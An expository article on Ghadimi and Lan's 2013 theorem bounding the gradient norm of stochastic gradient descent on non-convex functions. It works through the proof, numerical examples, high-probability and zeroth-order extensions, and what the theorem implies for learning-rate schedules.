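# Ghadimi and Lan's analysis of stochastic gradient descent on non-convex functions, and its use to justify learning-rate schedules

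## Stochastic gradient descent, learning rates and stationary points

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for fitting a model's parameters to data, and most methods for training today's neural networks are variants of it. SGD starts from some setting of the parameters, uses a few training examples to estimate which small change would reduce the model's error, makes that change, and repeats. A number called the learning rate controls the size of each change. It matters a great deal in practice, and people usually vary it during training according to a schedule.

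In *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved that SGD reaches, on average, points where the training objective is nearly flat, provided the learning rate is proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. Researchers cite the theorem to justify learning-rate schedules and in work that estimates how a single training example affected a trained model. How much it supports either use depends on what "nearly flat" means.

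### The objective and the update

The goal of training is to minimise an objective f(θ), where θ is the list of all the model's parameters. In machine learning, f is usually the mean loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how badly the model handles each example. For instance, if the model has one parameter, the training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on example z is ½(θ − z)², then f is lowest at the mean of the data, θ = 3.

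The gradient ∇f(θ) is the vector of slopes of f, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. In the toy problem it is θ − 3, which equals 2 at θ = 5. Computing the gradient exactly takes a pass over every example, which is slow when there are millions. SGD therefore uses an estimate g_t from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. At θ = 5, the examples 1, 2 and 6 used individually give estimates of 4, 3 and −1. These average to the true value, 2, but the last has the wrong sign.

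The SGD update subtracts a multiple of the estimate:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, which optimisation researchers call the step size. With η_t = 0.1, drawing the example 1 moves θ from 5 to 4.6, towards the minimum, and drawing the example 6 moves it to 5.1, away from the minimum. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, state more generally that a single step need not go downhill, so long as the steps do so in expectation.

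The learning-rate schedule is the sequence η_1, ..., η_T, where T, the total number of steps, is called the horizon. A schedule has a scale and a shape. For example, (0.1, 0.05, 0.025) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.05) have the same shape, but the second has twice the scale. The step sum S = η_1 + ... + η_T and the squared-step sum Q = η_1² + ... + η_T² will come up repeatedly. Three steps with a learning rate of 0.1 give S = 0.3 and Q = 0.03.

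The influence of a training example is how the trained parameters would change if training left that example out. In the toy problem, dropping the 6 moves the minimum from 3 to 1.5. People use influence to find mislabelled or harmful examples and to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. They estimate it because retraining the model once per example would take far too much computation.

### Convexity, smoothness and noise

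A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. For example, θ² is convex. The double well ¼(θ² − 1)², an example from Pilanci's Stanford lecture slides *Gradient descent on nonconvex smooth functions*, is non-convex because the line joining its minima at −1 and 1 passes under the hump between them. Neural network objectives are non-convex in a much more complicated way.

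Smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change. A function is smooth with constant L if, for every pair of points,

‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖

The toy objective has L = 1, and 50θ² has L = 100. The function |θ| has no such constant, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The double well satisfies the inequality with L = 11 between −2 and 2, but its curvature, 3θ² − 1, grows without limit further out, so no single L works on the whole line.

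Smoothness matters because it limits how wrong a straight-line prediction of f can be:

f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Minimising the right-hand side over θ′ gives a gradient step with learning rate 1/L, as Pilanci shows, and that step lowers f by at least ‖∇f(θ)‖²/(2L). This is why learning rates in the theory are expressed in units of 1/L. Much larger steps can overshoot. In the toy problem, where 1/L = 1, an exact gradient step from θ = 5 with learning rate 3 lands on −1, twice as far from the minimum as before.

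Finally, Ghadimi and Lan assume that the noisy gradient estimate is right on average, E[g_t] = ∇f(θ_t), and that its variance is bounded, E‖g_t − ∇f(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ². In the toy problem, the three single-example estimates differ from the true gradient by 2, 1 and −3, so σ² = 14/3 for every θ. A minibatch of b independent draws divides the variance by b but requires b times as much computation per step. With two draws, the variance falls to 7/3.

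### Stationary points and points that resemble them

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. Stationary points include minima, such as θ = 3 in the toy problem, and maxima, such as the top of the hump in the double well.

With two or more parameters, there can also be saddles. The function x² − y² has zero gradient at the origin, which is the lowest point along the x-axis and the highest along the y-axis. Noiseless gradient descent from (1, 0) converges to this saddle. If it starts at (1, 0.000001) with learning rate 0.1, the gradient norm falls to about 0.0014 after 34 steps, even though the point is not near a minimum. Meanwhile y grows by 20 per cent a step, and by step 76 it has passed 1. Saddles can also be very common. Pilanci adds up n copies of the double well, one per coordinate, and the sum has 3ⁿ stationary points, of which only 2ⁿ are minima. For n = 10, there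 are 59,049 stationary points and 1,024 minima.

A plateau is a region where f barely changes. Suppose a rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks, outputs max(0, θ) and should output 1, with loss ½(max(0, θ) − 1)². For every negative θ the output is 0, the loss is ½ and the gradient is exactly zero, so every negative θ is a stationary point, even though the loss falls to 0 at θ = 1. Kakade warns of this case, a network whose rectified units have all switched off, in the course notes *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*. The notes also cover a milder case, in which units with an S-shaped response saturate and their gradient is close to zero but not exactly zero.

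The function log(1 + x²) can have a small gradient far from any stationary point. It is smooth with L = 2, its gradient is 2x/(1 + x²), and its only stationary point is the minimum at x = 0, where its value is 0. At x = 1000 the gradient is only about 0.002, but the value is 13.8 and the minimum is a thousand units away. Gradient descent with learning rate 1/L would take roughly half a million steps to get from there to the minimum.

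The term "approximate stationary point" is therefore a little misleading. It means a point where the expected squared gradient norm is at most some tolerance ε, so x = 1000 qualifies for ε = 0.000004 even though no stationary point is near. Some papers apply the tolerance to the norm itself, which changes how the same result is written. A method that needs on the order of 1/ε² steps under the first convention needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ under the second.

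### Why non-convex theorems bound the gradient

A small gradient can mean little, so a proof that SGD finds the lowest value of f would be much better. For non-convex functions in general, no efficient method is likely to find it. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) goes through a classical argument for this. For any list of whole numbers a_1, ..., a_n, one can write a polynomial of degree four that is never negative and equals zero only where every coordinate is 1 or −1, the first is 1, and the sum a_1x_1 + ... + a_nx_n is zero. Its minimum is therefore zero exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

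The same survey gives a second argument, which does not depend on any conjecture about computation. Suppose f is defined on the unit cube in n dimensions and is zero everywhere except for one dip of depth ε in a small cell. If the slope of f is at most M, the cell can be as narrow as 2ε/M, so there are about (M/2ε)ⁿ places for the dip to be. An algorithm that only evaluates f and its derivatives gets only zeros until it samples the cell containing the dip. With M = 2, ε = 0.1 and ten parameters, there are ten billion cells. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a classical bound by Nemirovski and Yudin that is still exponential in the number of parameters when the derivatives of f change at a limited rate.

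The starting gap is Δ = f(θ_1) − f*, where f* is the greatest lower bound of f. Gradient descent without noise finds a point with squared gradient norm at most ε within 2LΔ/ε steps, a bound that does not explicitly depend on the number of parameters.

It is an open question how useful it is to find a point with a small gradient. Carmon and colleagues concede that for an arbitrary smooth function a small gradient is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". They defend the search for such points because in some problems, including certain forms of matrix completion, every stationary point of a suitable kind is a global minimum or close to one, and because local search works well on neural networks in practice. But the first reason is a theorem about problems other than neural network training, and a bound on the gradient does not explain why local search works well on neural networks.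 Kakade adds that it is computationally hard even to tell whether a given point with a small gradient is near a saddle, a local minimum or the global minimum.

### Theory before 2013

The subject begins with Robbins and Monro's *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), which gives a method for finding the level x at which an increasing function takes a given value, when each experiment at x returns only a noisy reading. Their example has the form of a dose-response test, where the aim is to find the dose to which a given fraction of subjects respond, and each trial shows only whether a subject responded. Their rule moves x against the observed error, with step sizes that shrink over time. If the function is the gradient of an objective to be minimised and the target value is zero, this rule is SGD.

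They proved that x converges to the right level under conditions which, in their modern form, require that S grow without limit as the number of steps goes to infinity while Q stays finite. The reasons are easy to see. If S were finite and the gradients bounded, the total distance SGD could travel would be finite too, and a distant starting point would put the solution out of reach. The second condition controls noise, since each step adds randomness with variance up to η_t²σ², and a finite Q keeps the total finite. Here are four schedules after a million steps:

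| Learning rate η_t | S | Q | Robbins–Monro conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.64 | 1.08 | Not met: S stays finite |
| 1/t | 14.4 | 1.64 | Met |
| 1/t^(3/4) | 123 | 2.61 | Met |
| 1/√t | 1,999 | 14.4 | Not met: Q grows without limit |

Convergence of this kind is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit of an endless run and gives no error bound at any particular step. In *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) give an example in which convergence is extremely slow. They minimise x²/10 from x = 1, without noise, using the textbook schedule 1/t. The iterates converge to zero, but after a billion steps x is still about 0.0136 (the paper gives a slightly higher figure, 0.015). With the schedule 5/t, the first step lands exactly on the minimum. A non-asymptotic guarantee, by contrast, bounds the error after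 any finite number of steps T, with explicit constants.

Two lines of work made the choice of schedule less delicate. In 1992 Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky analysed SGD with longer steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t, and took the average of the points visited as the answer. Kushner and Yang (1993) summarise the step-size condition this way in *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*. For strongly convex objectives, which are everywhere at least as curved as some fixed quadratic bowl, Polyak and Juditsky's method achieves the best possible asymptotic rate without fine-tuning the schedule.

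Nemirovski and colleagues, among them Juditsky and Lan, then set out finite-time bounds for any convex objective on a bounded region, building on earlier work by Nemirovski and Yudin. Let R be the greatest distance from the starting point to any point of the region, and let G² bound the expected squared norm of the gradient estimate. With a constant learning rate η, the average of the T points visited has an expected error in f of at most

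(R² + G²Tη²)/(2Tη)

The first part falls as η grows and the second part rises. The bound is smallest when η = R/(G√T), which gives an error of at most RG/√T. So the convex theory already included a constant learning rate proportional to 1/√T four years before Ghadimi and Lan's theorem. If η is too large or too small by a factor of three, the bound grows by at most a factor of three, a small increase compared with the one in the 1/t example.

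Averaging relies on convexity, though. The value of a convex function at an average of points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. In the double well, which is not convex, the average of the two minima lies at the top of the hump.

Some asymptotic results already existed for noisy non-convex objectives. In *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024) review older theorems showing that the iterates approach the set of solutions, even when there are several, provided the iterates stay bounded. They consider this a very strong assumption. Ghadimi and Lan wrote in their introduction that they knew of no stochastic approximation method able to handle non-convex objectives. That seems fair for finite-time rates, but it is too strong for asymptotic convergence.

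A finite-time bound on the gradient norm was already known for gradient descent without noise. Ghadimi and Lan credit it to Yurii Nesterov, as do Carmon and colleagues. The bound holds because each step with learning rate 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(θ_t)‖²/(2L), and f can fall by at most Δ in total. The squared gradient norms along the path therefore add up to at most 2LΔ, so the smallest of the first T is at most 2LΔ/T.

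The first step of this argument fails for SGD because noise can make an update increase f, and often does near a stationary point, where a gradient step can reduce f only slightly. Ghadimi and Lan also point out that even if one of the T points visited has a small gradient, identifying it would require the exact gradient at each point, and SGD has only noisy estimates.

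## What Ghadimi and Lan proved in 2013

To deal with the noise, Ghadimi and Lan bounded the average squared gradient norm over the whole run, rather than guaranteeing anything about a particular step or point. Their algorithm returns a random point from the path, so this average is also the expected squared gradient norm at that point. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Assumptions and algorithm

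Ghadimi and Lan assume that the gradient estimate is unbiased with variance at most σ², that f is smooth with constant L over the whole parameter space, and that f never goes below some finite value f*. The same σ has to work at every θ. The mean and variance are taken over the randomness of step t alone, with everything earlier held fixed. This condition is needed because errors that average to zero over many runs can still work against progress at every step. In one dimension, for example, this could happen if the error were +1 whenever the gradient is negative and −1 whenever it is positive.

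The algorithm, which they call the randomized stochastic gradient method, is SGD with a random stopping time. One fixes the horizon T and a schedule in which every η_t is below 2/L. Before training starts, one draws a number R between 1 and T with probabilities

P(R = t) = (2η_t − Lη_t²) / Σ_s (2η_s − Lη_s²)

and then runs SGD until it reaches θ_R, which is the output. If the learning rate is constant, all T points are equally likely. If L = 10 and the three learning rates are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the probabilities are about 46, 34 and 20 per cent. The draw costs nothing, and with a constant learning rate it saves about half the steps on average. People who train neural networks keep the last point instead, which the theorem does not cover.

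### The proof

The proof starts from the smoothness inequality:

f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, derive the bound by moving from θ to θ′ in a straight line. With z = θ′ − θ, the change in f is the integral of z·∇f(θ + sz) as s goes from 0 to 1. Replacing ∇f(θ + sz) with ∇f(θ) changes the integrand by at most ‖z‖ · Ls‖z‖ = Ls‖z‖², so it changes the integral by at most (L/2)‖z‖².

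Now apply the inequality to one step of SGD, where θ_{t+1} − θ_t = −η_t g_t:

f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ f(θ_t) − η_t ∇f(θ_t)·g_t + (L/2)η_t²‖g_t‖²

Next, split the estimate into the true gradient and an error, g_t = ∇f(θ_t) + δ_t, then expand the square and collect terms:

f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ f(θ_t) − (η_t − (L/2)η_t²)‖∇f(θ_t)‖² − (η_t − Lη_t²)∇f(θ_t)·δ_t + (L/2)η_t²‖δ_t‖²

The first term after f(θ_t) is the progress that an exact gradient step would guarantee. The second can have either sign, depending on whether the error points uphill or downhill. The third is an increase that the error causes whichever way it points.

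Now add up these inequalities for t = 1 to T. Each f(θ_t) between the first and the last appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves f(θ_1) − f(θ_{T+1}). Since f(θ_{T+1}) ≥ f*, this difference is at most Δ:

Σ(η_t − (L/2)η_t²)‖∇f(θ_t)‖² ≤ Δ − Σ(η_t − Lη_t²)∇f(θ_t)·δ_t + (L/2)Σ η_t²‖δ_t‖²

Then take expectations. Once the history up to step t is fixed, ∇f(θ_t) is a fixed vector and δ_t has mean zero, so every term of the middle sum vanishes. The expected value of ‖δ_t‖² is at most σ², and the sum of the η_t² is Q:

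Σ(η_t − (L/2)η_t²) E‖∇f(θ_t)‖² ≤ Δ + (L/2)σ²Q

Finally, double both sides and divide by Σ(2η_t − Lη_t²), which equals 2S − LQ. The left-hand side is now a weighted average of the expected squared gradient norms, and the weights are exactly the probabilities P(R = t). Since R is independent of the noise, that average is E‖∇f(θ_R)‖². This gives their Theorem 2.1:

E‖∇f(θ_R)‖² ≤ (2Δ + Lσ²Q) / (2S − LQ)

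Ghadimi and Lan write it in terms of D = √(2Δ/L), with both sides divided by L:

E‖∇f(θ_R)‖²/L ≤ (D² + σ²Q) / (2S − LQ)

The odd-looking rule for drawing R is thus just whatever makes the last step work. The condition η_t < 2/L keeps the weights positive.

Smoothness gives the inequality for a single step, and the lower bound on f limits how far the objective can fall in total. Unbiasedness removes the middle sum, and the variance bound controls the last one. The proof never uses convexity. Nemirovski and colleagues needed it because they averaged the points SGD visited, whereas Ghadimi and Lan average squared gradient norms, which are just numbers. The number of parameters matters only through any effect it has on L, Δ and σ.

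In the earlier toy problem, with data 1, 2 and 6, the theorem's bound is close to the exact value. The problem has L = 1 and σ² = 14/3. Starting at θ = 5 gives Δ = 2, and taking 100 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.1 gives S = 10 and Q = 1. The theorem then gives an upper bound of 0.456 on the expected squared gradient. The exact value is 0.443, which can be computed because each step multiplies the expected squared distance from 3 by 0.81 and adds 0.047. The smoothness inequality is an equality for a quadratic like this one, so the gap comes only from replacing f(θ_{T+1}) with f* in the proof.

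### What was new about it

Earlier work had used the same inequality to analyze non-convex objectives. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that, under the Robbins–Monro conditions on the schedule, either f goes to minus infinity or the gradient converges to zero with probability one. In some respects their theorem is stronger than Ghadimi and Lan's. It does not require f to have a lower bound, it allows the noise variance to grow with the squared gradient norm, and it describes the gradient in the limit rather than at a randomly chosen iterate. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace this kind of result to Poljak and Tsypkin, who showed in 1973 under similar conditions that the gradient norm repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero if f has a lower bound.

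The older proofs give no rate. They show that the infinite sum of η_t‖∇f(θ_t)‖² is finite, so the gradients cannot all stay large. Ghadimi and Lan stop the sum at T and divide, which gives a bound for any finite run. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Nonconvex Convergence of SGD* (2023) credits them with the first treatment of non-convex convergence of SGD. Sra's 2017 lecture slides, *Optimization for Machine Learning*, more accurately credit them with the "first non-asymptotic rates to stationarity".

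The result can be stated without the random output. For a fixed learning rate, Bottou and colleagues give a textbook version that bounds the average squared gradient over the path directly. Drawing a point at random from the path turns this into a bound for a single point that somebody could use.

### The constant learning rate

The theorem allows any schedule below 2/L. To get a rate out of it, Ghadimi and Lan take a constant learning rate η, so that S = Tη and Q = Tη². The bound becomes

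E‖∇f(θ_R)‖²/L ≤ (D² + σ²Tη²) / (Tη(2 − Lη))

If η is at most 1/L, then 2 − Lη is at least 1, and the right-hand side is no larger than

D²/(Tη) + σ²η

The trade-off is the same as in the convex bound of Nemirovski and colleagues: longer steps cover more ground but let in more noise. The two parts are equal, and their sum is smallest, at η = D/(σ√T). For short runs or very quiet gradients this value can exceed 1/L, where the step from the previous formula no longer holds, so Ghadimi and Lan cap it:

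η = min{1/L, D/(σ√T)}

With this choice, 1/η is the larger of L and σ√T/D, which is at most their sum. Substituting gives Corollary 2.2, the result that people usually have in mind when they cite the paper:

E‖∇f(θ_R)‖²/L ≤ LD²/T + 2Dσ/√T

A quadratic bowl with curvature L has height Δ at distance D from its lowest point, so D is roughly how far the parameters would have to travel to reach the minimum if f were such a bowl. If the gradient were zero everywhere, noise alone would move SGD a typical distance of ησ√T from its starting point in T steps. The recommended learning rate makes this distance equal to D.

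The first term of the bound, LD²/T, is what would remain without noise. Multiplied by L, it equals 2LΔ/T, the bound for noiseless gradient descent. The second term, 2Dσ/√T, is the effect of noise. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while the first shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the second term dominates in any sufficiently long run.

For a numerical example, take L = 10, Δ = 5 and σ = 1, so that D = 1. The cap of 1/L = 0.1 applies up to T = 100, and after that the learning rate is 1/√T. The last three columns of this table have been multiplied through by L, so that they refer to E‖∇f(θ_R)‖² itself:

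| Steps T | Learning rate η | Noiseless term | Noise term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |

Going from ten thousand steps to a million reduces the bound on the squared norm about tenfold. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of that, so a hundred times more training shrinks it roughly threefold, from about 0.46 to about 0.14. For comparison, the gradient norm at the starting point could be as large as √(2LΔ) = 10.

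On long runs, the corollary's bound is almost twice as large as the theorem's, because the corollary replaces 2 − Lη, which is then close to 2, with 1. Putting η = 0.01 and T = 10,000 into Theorem 2.1 gives 0.105 instead of the corollary's 0.21. The difference does not affect the rate, but it matters when comparing the bound with an actual run.

The corollary can be solved for the number of steps needed to reach a tolerance ε. In the example, getting the expected squared gradient norm below 0.01 takes about 4 million steps, and getting it below 0.001 takes about 400 million. Without noise, it would take 10,000 and 100,000 steps. In general, SGD needs on the order of 1/ε² steps and noiseless gradient descent on the order of 1/ε. Sra points out that this comparison leaves out the computation per step, since gradient descent has to go through all n training examples each time. If σ = 1 describes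 the noise from a single example and there are a million examples, gradient descent needs 10 billion single-example gradients to reach 0.01, while SGD needs 4 million. For very small tolerances, gradient descent needs fewer, because its total grows with 1/ε for a given dataset, while SGD's grows with 1/ε² however large the dataset is.

By 2018 the rate was familiar enough that Allen-Zhu (2018), in *How To Make the Gradients Small Stochastically*, listed it as "folklore". Allen-Zhu writes it as 1/ε⁴ because he applies the tolerance to the norm itself. Researchers still prove guarantees of this form. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, used AI agents to search for new optimisation theorems and the proof checker Lean to verify them. One of their results concerns Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. If the noise has finite variance,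 a uniformly random point from Adam's path has expected gradient norm at most ε after on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient computations, the same exponent as for SGD. The exponent rises to 5 if the noise has finite moments only up to order 1.5.

### When L and D are unknown

The formula for η contains three quantities that nobody knows exactly for a real model, and Ghadimi and Lan discuss what happens when they are guessed wrong. With a guess D̃ in place of D, the noise term becomes (D̃ + D²/D̃)σ/√T, which is still proportional to 1/√T. A guess three times too large or too small multiplies this term by 5/3, and a guess ten times too large or too small multiplies it by about 5. In the example at T = 10,000, a tenfold error raises the whole bound from 0.21 to about 1.02.

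L affects the formula directly through the cap. Overestimating L makes the cap too low, but this matters only if the cap falls below D̃/(σ√T). With D̃ = 1, T = 10,000 and a true L of 10, using 100 in the cap leaves the learning rate unchanged, while using 1,000 lowers it to 0.001 and raises the bound to about 1.01. More generally, Ghadimi and Lan show that the value of L used in the cap can be up to √T times too large and still give the 1/√T rate.

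Ghadimi and Lan still regard the need for an estimate of L as a possible drawback. Noiseless methods can avoid it with a line search, which tries several step lengths and checks how much f falls, but SGD cannot do this check because neither f nor its gradient is known exactly. They suggest estimating L from stochastic gradients at a few trial points. More recently, Lan (2024) developed "auto-conditioned" step sizes, which estimate L from gradients collected earlier in the same run. Such an estimate can be too low, but Lan shows how to control the resulting error. The stochastic versions have guarantees comparable to those of methods that are given L in advance.

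The step size η also depends on the number of steps, T. If η stays at 0.01 as T grows indefinitely, the bound from Theorem 2.1 levels off at about 0.053. Bottou and colleagues note that a smaller fixed step lowers this level but slows the approach to it. Ghadimi and Lan also list an increasing and a decreasing schedule with similar convergence rates.

### Convex objectives

The same algorithm does better if f happens to be convex. Let D_X be the distance from the starting point to a minimum θ*. Ghadimi and Lan prove that

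E[f(θ_R) − f*] ≤ (D_X² + σ²Q) / (2S − LQ)

The right-hand side is the same as in Theorem 2.1, with D_X in place of D. The left-hand side is now the error in f itself, so a small value means that f is close to its minimum at the point the algorithm returns.

The proof tracks the squared distance to the minimum, ‖θ_t − θ*‖², instead of f. Expanding the square after one update gives a term −2η_t g_t·(θ_t − θ*). The proof then uses the convexity of f, which makes ∇f(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ*) at least f(θ_t) − f*. After that, the distances cancel in pairs, as the function values did before. The inequality can fail when f is non-convex, because the downhill direction may lead away from the global minimum.

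With a constant learning rate, the bound becomes LD_X²/T + 2D_Xσ/√T. Suppose f in the numerical example is 5θ² and training starts at θ = 1. Then L = 10, Δ = 5 and D_X = D = 1. After 10,000 steps, the expected value of f at the random point is at most 0.021, down from 5 at the start.

This bound is close to the best possible. Lan had already obtained an optimal bound, on the order of LD_X²/T² + D_Xσ/√T, with a noisy version of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. The noise terms in the two bounds match up to a constant, and no method can improve their dependence on T. Only the noiseless term is worse than Lan's, and it is negligible on long runs. It helps in practice that the user can run the algorithm without knowing whether f is convex, although the ideal learning rate uses D_X if f is convex and D if it isn't. Later work has sharpened the constants. *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes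 for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives upper bounds for smooth convex problems, and worst-case functions that attain them, for a wide range of schedules.

Convexity does not by itself give a better rate for the gradient. A smooth function satisfies ‖∇f(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(f(θ) − f*), so the convex bound on f(θ) − f* also bounds the gradient, but the result still needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, as in the non-convex case. Allen-Zhu reduced this to roughly 1/ε for convex functions with an algorithm that runs SGD in several rounds, each adding a quadratic penalty for moving away from the previous round's answer.

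### A guarantee for a single run

Corollary 2.2 bounds an average over many hypothetical runs, but people usually train a large model once. The simplest way to bound the result of a single run is to use Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds λ times its mean with probability at most 1/λ. In the example with a million steps, the mean of the squared gradient norm is at most 0.0201, so the probability that the squared norm exceeds 2.01 in a single run is at most 1 per cent.

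This is a weak statement, and strengthening it takes far more training. Guaranteeing a squared norm below 0.2 with 99 per cent probability requires a mean of 0.002, which takes about 100 million steps. On long runs, the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the permitted failure probability, so making failure ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps.

Ghadimi and Lan's two-phase method requires less computation. The first phase runs the algorithm m times independently from the same starting point, which gives m candidates. The second phase estimates the gradient at each candidate from K new samples and returns the candidate whose estimate has the smallest norm.

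Repeating the run lowers the chance that every candidate has a large gradient. Let B be the bound on the mean squared gradient norm from Corollary 2.2. By Markov's inequality, each candidate's squared gradient norm exceeds 2B with probability at most one half. The runs are independent, so the probability that all m candidates exceed 2B is at most 2^(−m), or 0.4 per cent for eight runs.

The estimates in the second phase are noisy too, so the method may not return the best candidate. Write e_s for the error in the estimate at candidate s. Using the inequality ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖² twice, Ghadimi and Lan show that the squared gradient norm at the chosen point θ̂ is at most

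4 min_s ‖∇f(θ̂_s)‖² + 4 max_s ‖e_s‖² + 2‖e_chosen‖²

where θ̂_s is candidate s. Averaging K samples reduces the variance of each estimate to at most σ²/K, and so each squared error exceeds λσ²/K with probability at most 1/λ. Combining these facts gives

‖∇f(θ̂)‖² ≤ 8B + 6λσ²/K

with probability at least 1 − (m + 1)/λ − 2^(−m), for any λ > 0.

With eight runs of a million steps each, K = 270,000 and λ = 1,800, the failure probability is below 1 per cent and the bound is about 0.2. This takes about 10 million gradient computations in total, a tenth of what a single long run needs for the same guarantee under Markov's inequality. If the noise is also light-tailed, meaning roughly that large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution, K = 10,000 is enough. Some computation for checking is unavoidable, however. Allen-Zhu observes that even deciding whether the gradient norm at one given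 point is below r or above 2r takes on the order of σ²/r² samples.

Nesterov and Vial's earlier two-phase method for convex problems averaged the candidates, which would be unsafe here for the same reason that averaging along the path is. Ghadimi and Lan also mention picking the candidate with the lowest estimated loss. This is closer to what people do when they train several models and keep the best one, but the theorem covers only choosing by gradient norm.

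For light-tailed noise, later work made the repeated runs largely unnecessary. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *High Probability Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, analyse a single run of ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate that, on long runs, is smaller than Ghadimi and Lan's by a factor of √2. With probability at least 1 − p, the average squared gradient norm along the path is at most

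2LΔ/T + 5σ√(LΔ/T) + 12σ² log(1/p)/T

The failure probability p affects only the last term, which falls in proportion to 1/T. In the example with a million steps, where σ now measures the light-tailed noise, lowering the failure probability from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the bound only from 0.0355 to 0.0356.

The result of Liu and colleagues is about the path as a whole, though, and individual points on it can still have large gradients. At least half of the points have a squared gradient norm of no more than twice the average, but finding one of them takes a further step. *High Probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sub-Weibull Noise* (2020), which allows heavier-tailed noise, uses Ghadimi and Lan's second phase as that step, without the repeated runs the phase was designed for.

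### Optimising with function values alone

The rest of the 2013 paper deals with problems where gradients are not available, for example when f is the average output of a simulation. The user can choose θ and observe a noisy value F(θ, ξ), where ξ is the randomness in the evaluation. Ghadimi and Lan assume that F(θ, ξ) equals f(θ) on average and that F is smooth in θ for almost every ξ, which is a stronger assumption than their earlier one that f is smooth.

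They estimate the gradient with a method due to Nesterov. At each step, one draws a random direction u from a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, where n is the number of parameters. One then evaluates F at θ_t and at a nearby point θ_t + μu, with the same ξ both times, and uses

g_t = u (F(θ_t + μu, ξ) − F(θ_t, ξ)) / μ

When μ is small, the fraction is approximately the slope of F in the direction u. Multiplying by u and averaging over all directions recovers the gradient.

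Unlike an ordinary stochastic gradient, this estimate is slightly biased, because its mean is the gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at each point is an average of f over nearby points. The bias is at most (μ/2)L(n + 3)^(3/2), so a small enough μ makes it negligible. In the example with n = 96 and 10,000 steps, the theorem requires μ to be no larger than about 0.00007.

The second problem is more serious. A random direction in n dimensions is mostly perpendicular to the gradient, so a typical estimate points almost entirely the wrong way, and only the average is right. If v is the true gradient, the estimate u(u·v) has an expected squared length of (n + 2)‖v‖². The noise therefore grows with the number of parameters even if the function values themselves are exact. Ghadimi and Lan use a smaller learning rate to compensate, and their bound becomes

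E‖∇f(θ_R)‖²/L ≤ 12(n + 4)LD²/T + 8√(n + 4) Dσ/√T

With n = 96 and T = 10,000, the bound on the expected squared gradient norm is 20, compared with 0.21 when gradients are available. The number of steps needed for a given tolerance is on the order of n/ε², so by this bound, training a model with a billion parameters would take about a billion times as many steps as with the ordinary method. For smooth convex problems, the method also takes on the order of n/ε² steps to find a point whose value is within ε of the minimum. This improves on Nesterov's earlier bound by a factor of n, although Nesterov's result also covered nonsmooth convex functions.

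## How the learning rate depends on the total number of steps

Corollary 2.2 gives longer runs smaller learning rates. The reason lies in the two sums in Theorem 2.1:

E‖∇f(θ_R)‖²/L ≤ (D² + σ²Q) / (2S − LQ)

A larger S lowers the bound because it means more progress, and a larger Q raises the bound because it means more noise. The LQ in the denominator matters little on long runs. In the earlier million-step example, LQ is 10 and 2S is 2,000, so most of what follows leaves LQ out.

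### Balancing progress against noise

Doubling every learning rate doubles S but quadruples Q. To find the right balance, take a constant learning rate c/T^a, where a controls how fast the rate shrinks as runs get longer. Then S = cT^(1−a) and Q = c²T^(1−2a), and the bound is roughly

D²/(2cT^(1−a)) + cσ²/(2T^a)

The bound falls fastest with a = 1/2, when both parts fall as 1/√T. With a = 1/4, the first part falls as 1/T^(3/4) but the noise part falls only as 1/T^(1/4), and with a = 3/4 the two rates are swapped. In both of these cases the whole bound falls only as 1/T^(1/4), the rate of its slower part.

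At a = 1/2, S grows in proportion to √T, while Q equals c² for any T. This resembles the Robbins–Monro conditions, under which S grows without limit and Q stays finite. But those conditions describe a single endless run, whereas here each run has its own schedule, and longer runs use smaller learning rates that give the same Q.

The argument also works when the rate changes during training. Let h be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that describes the shape of the schedule, and set η_t = (c/√T)·h(t/T). Then S is about c√T times the mean of h, and Q is about c² times the mean of h². So every fixed shape with a finite mean square gives a bound proportional to 1/√T, as long as the rates stay below 2/L. The theorem therefore determines how the scale of the rates should depend on T, but it restricts the shape of the schedule very little.

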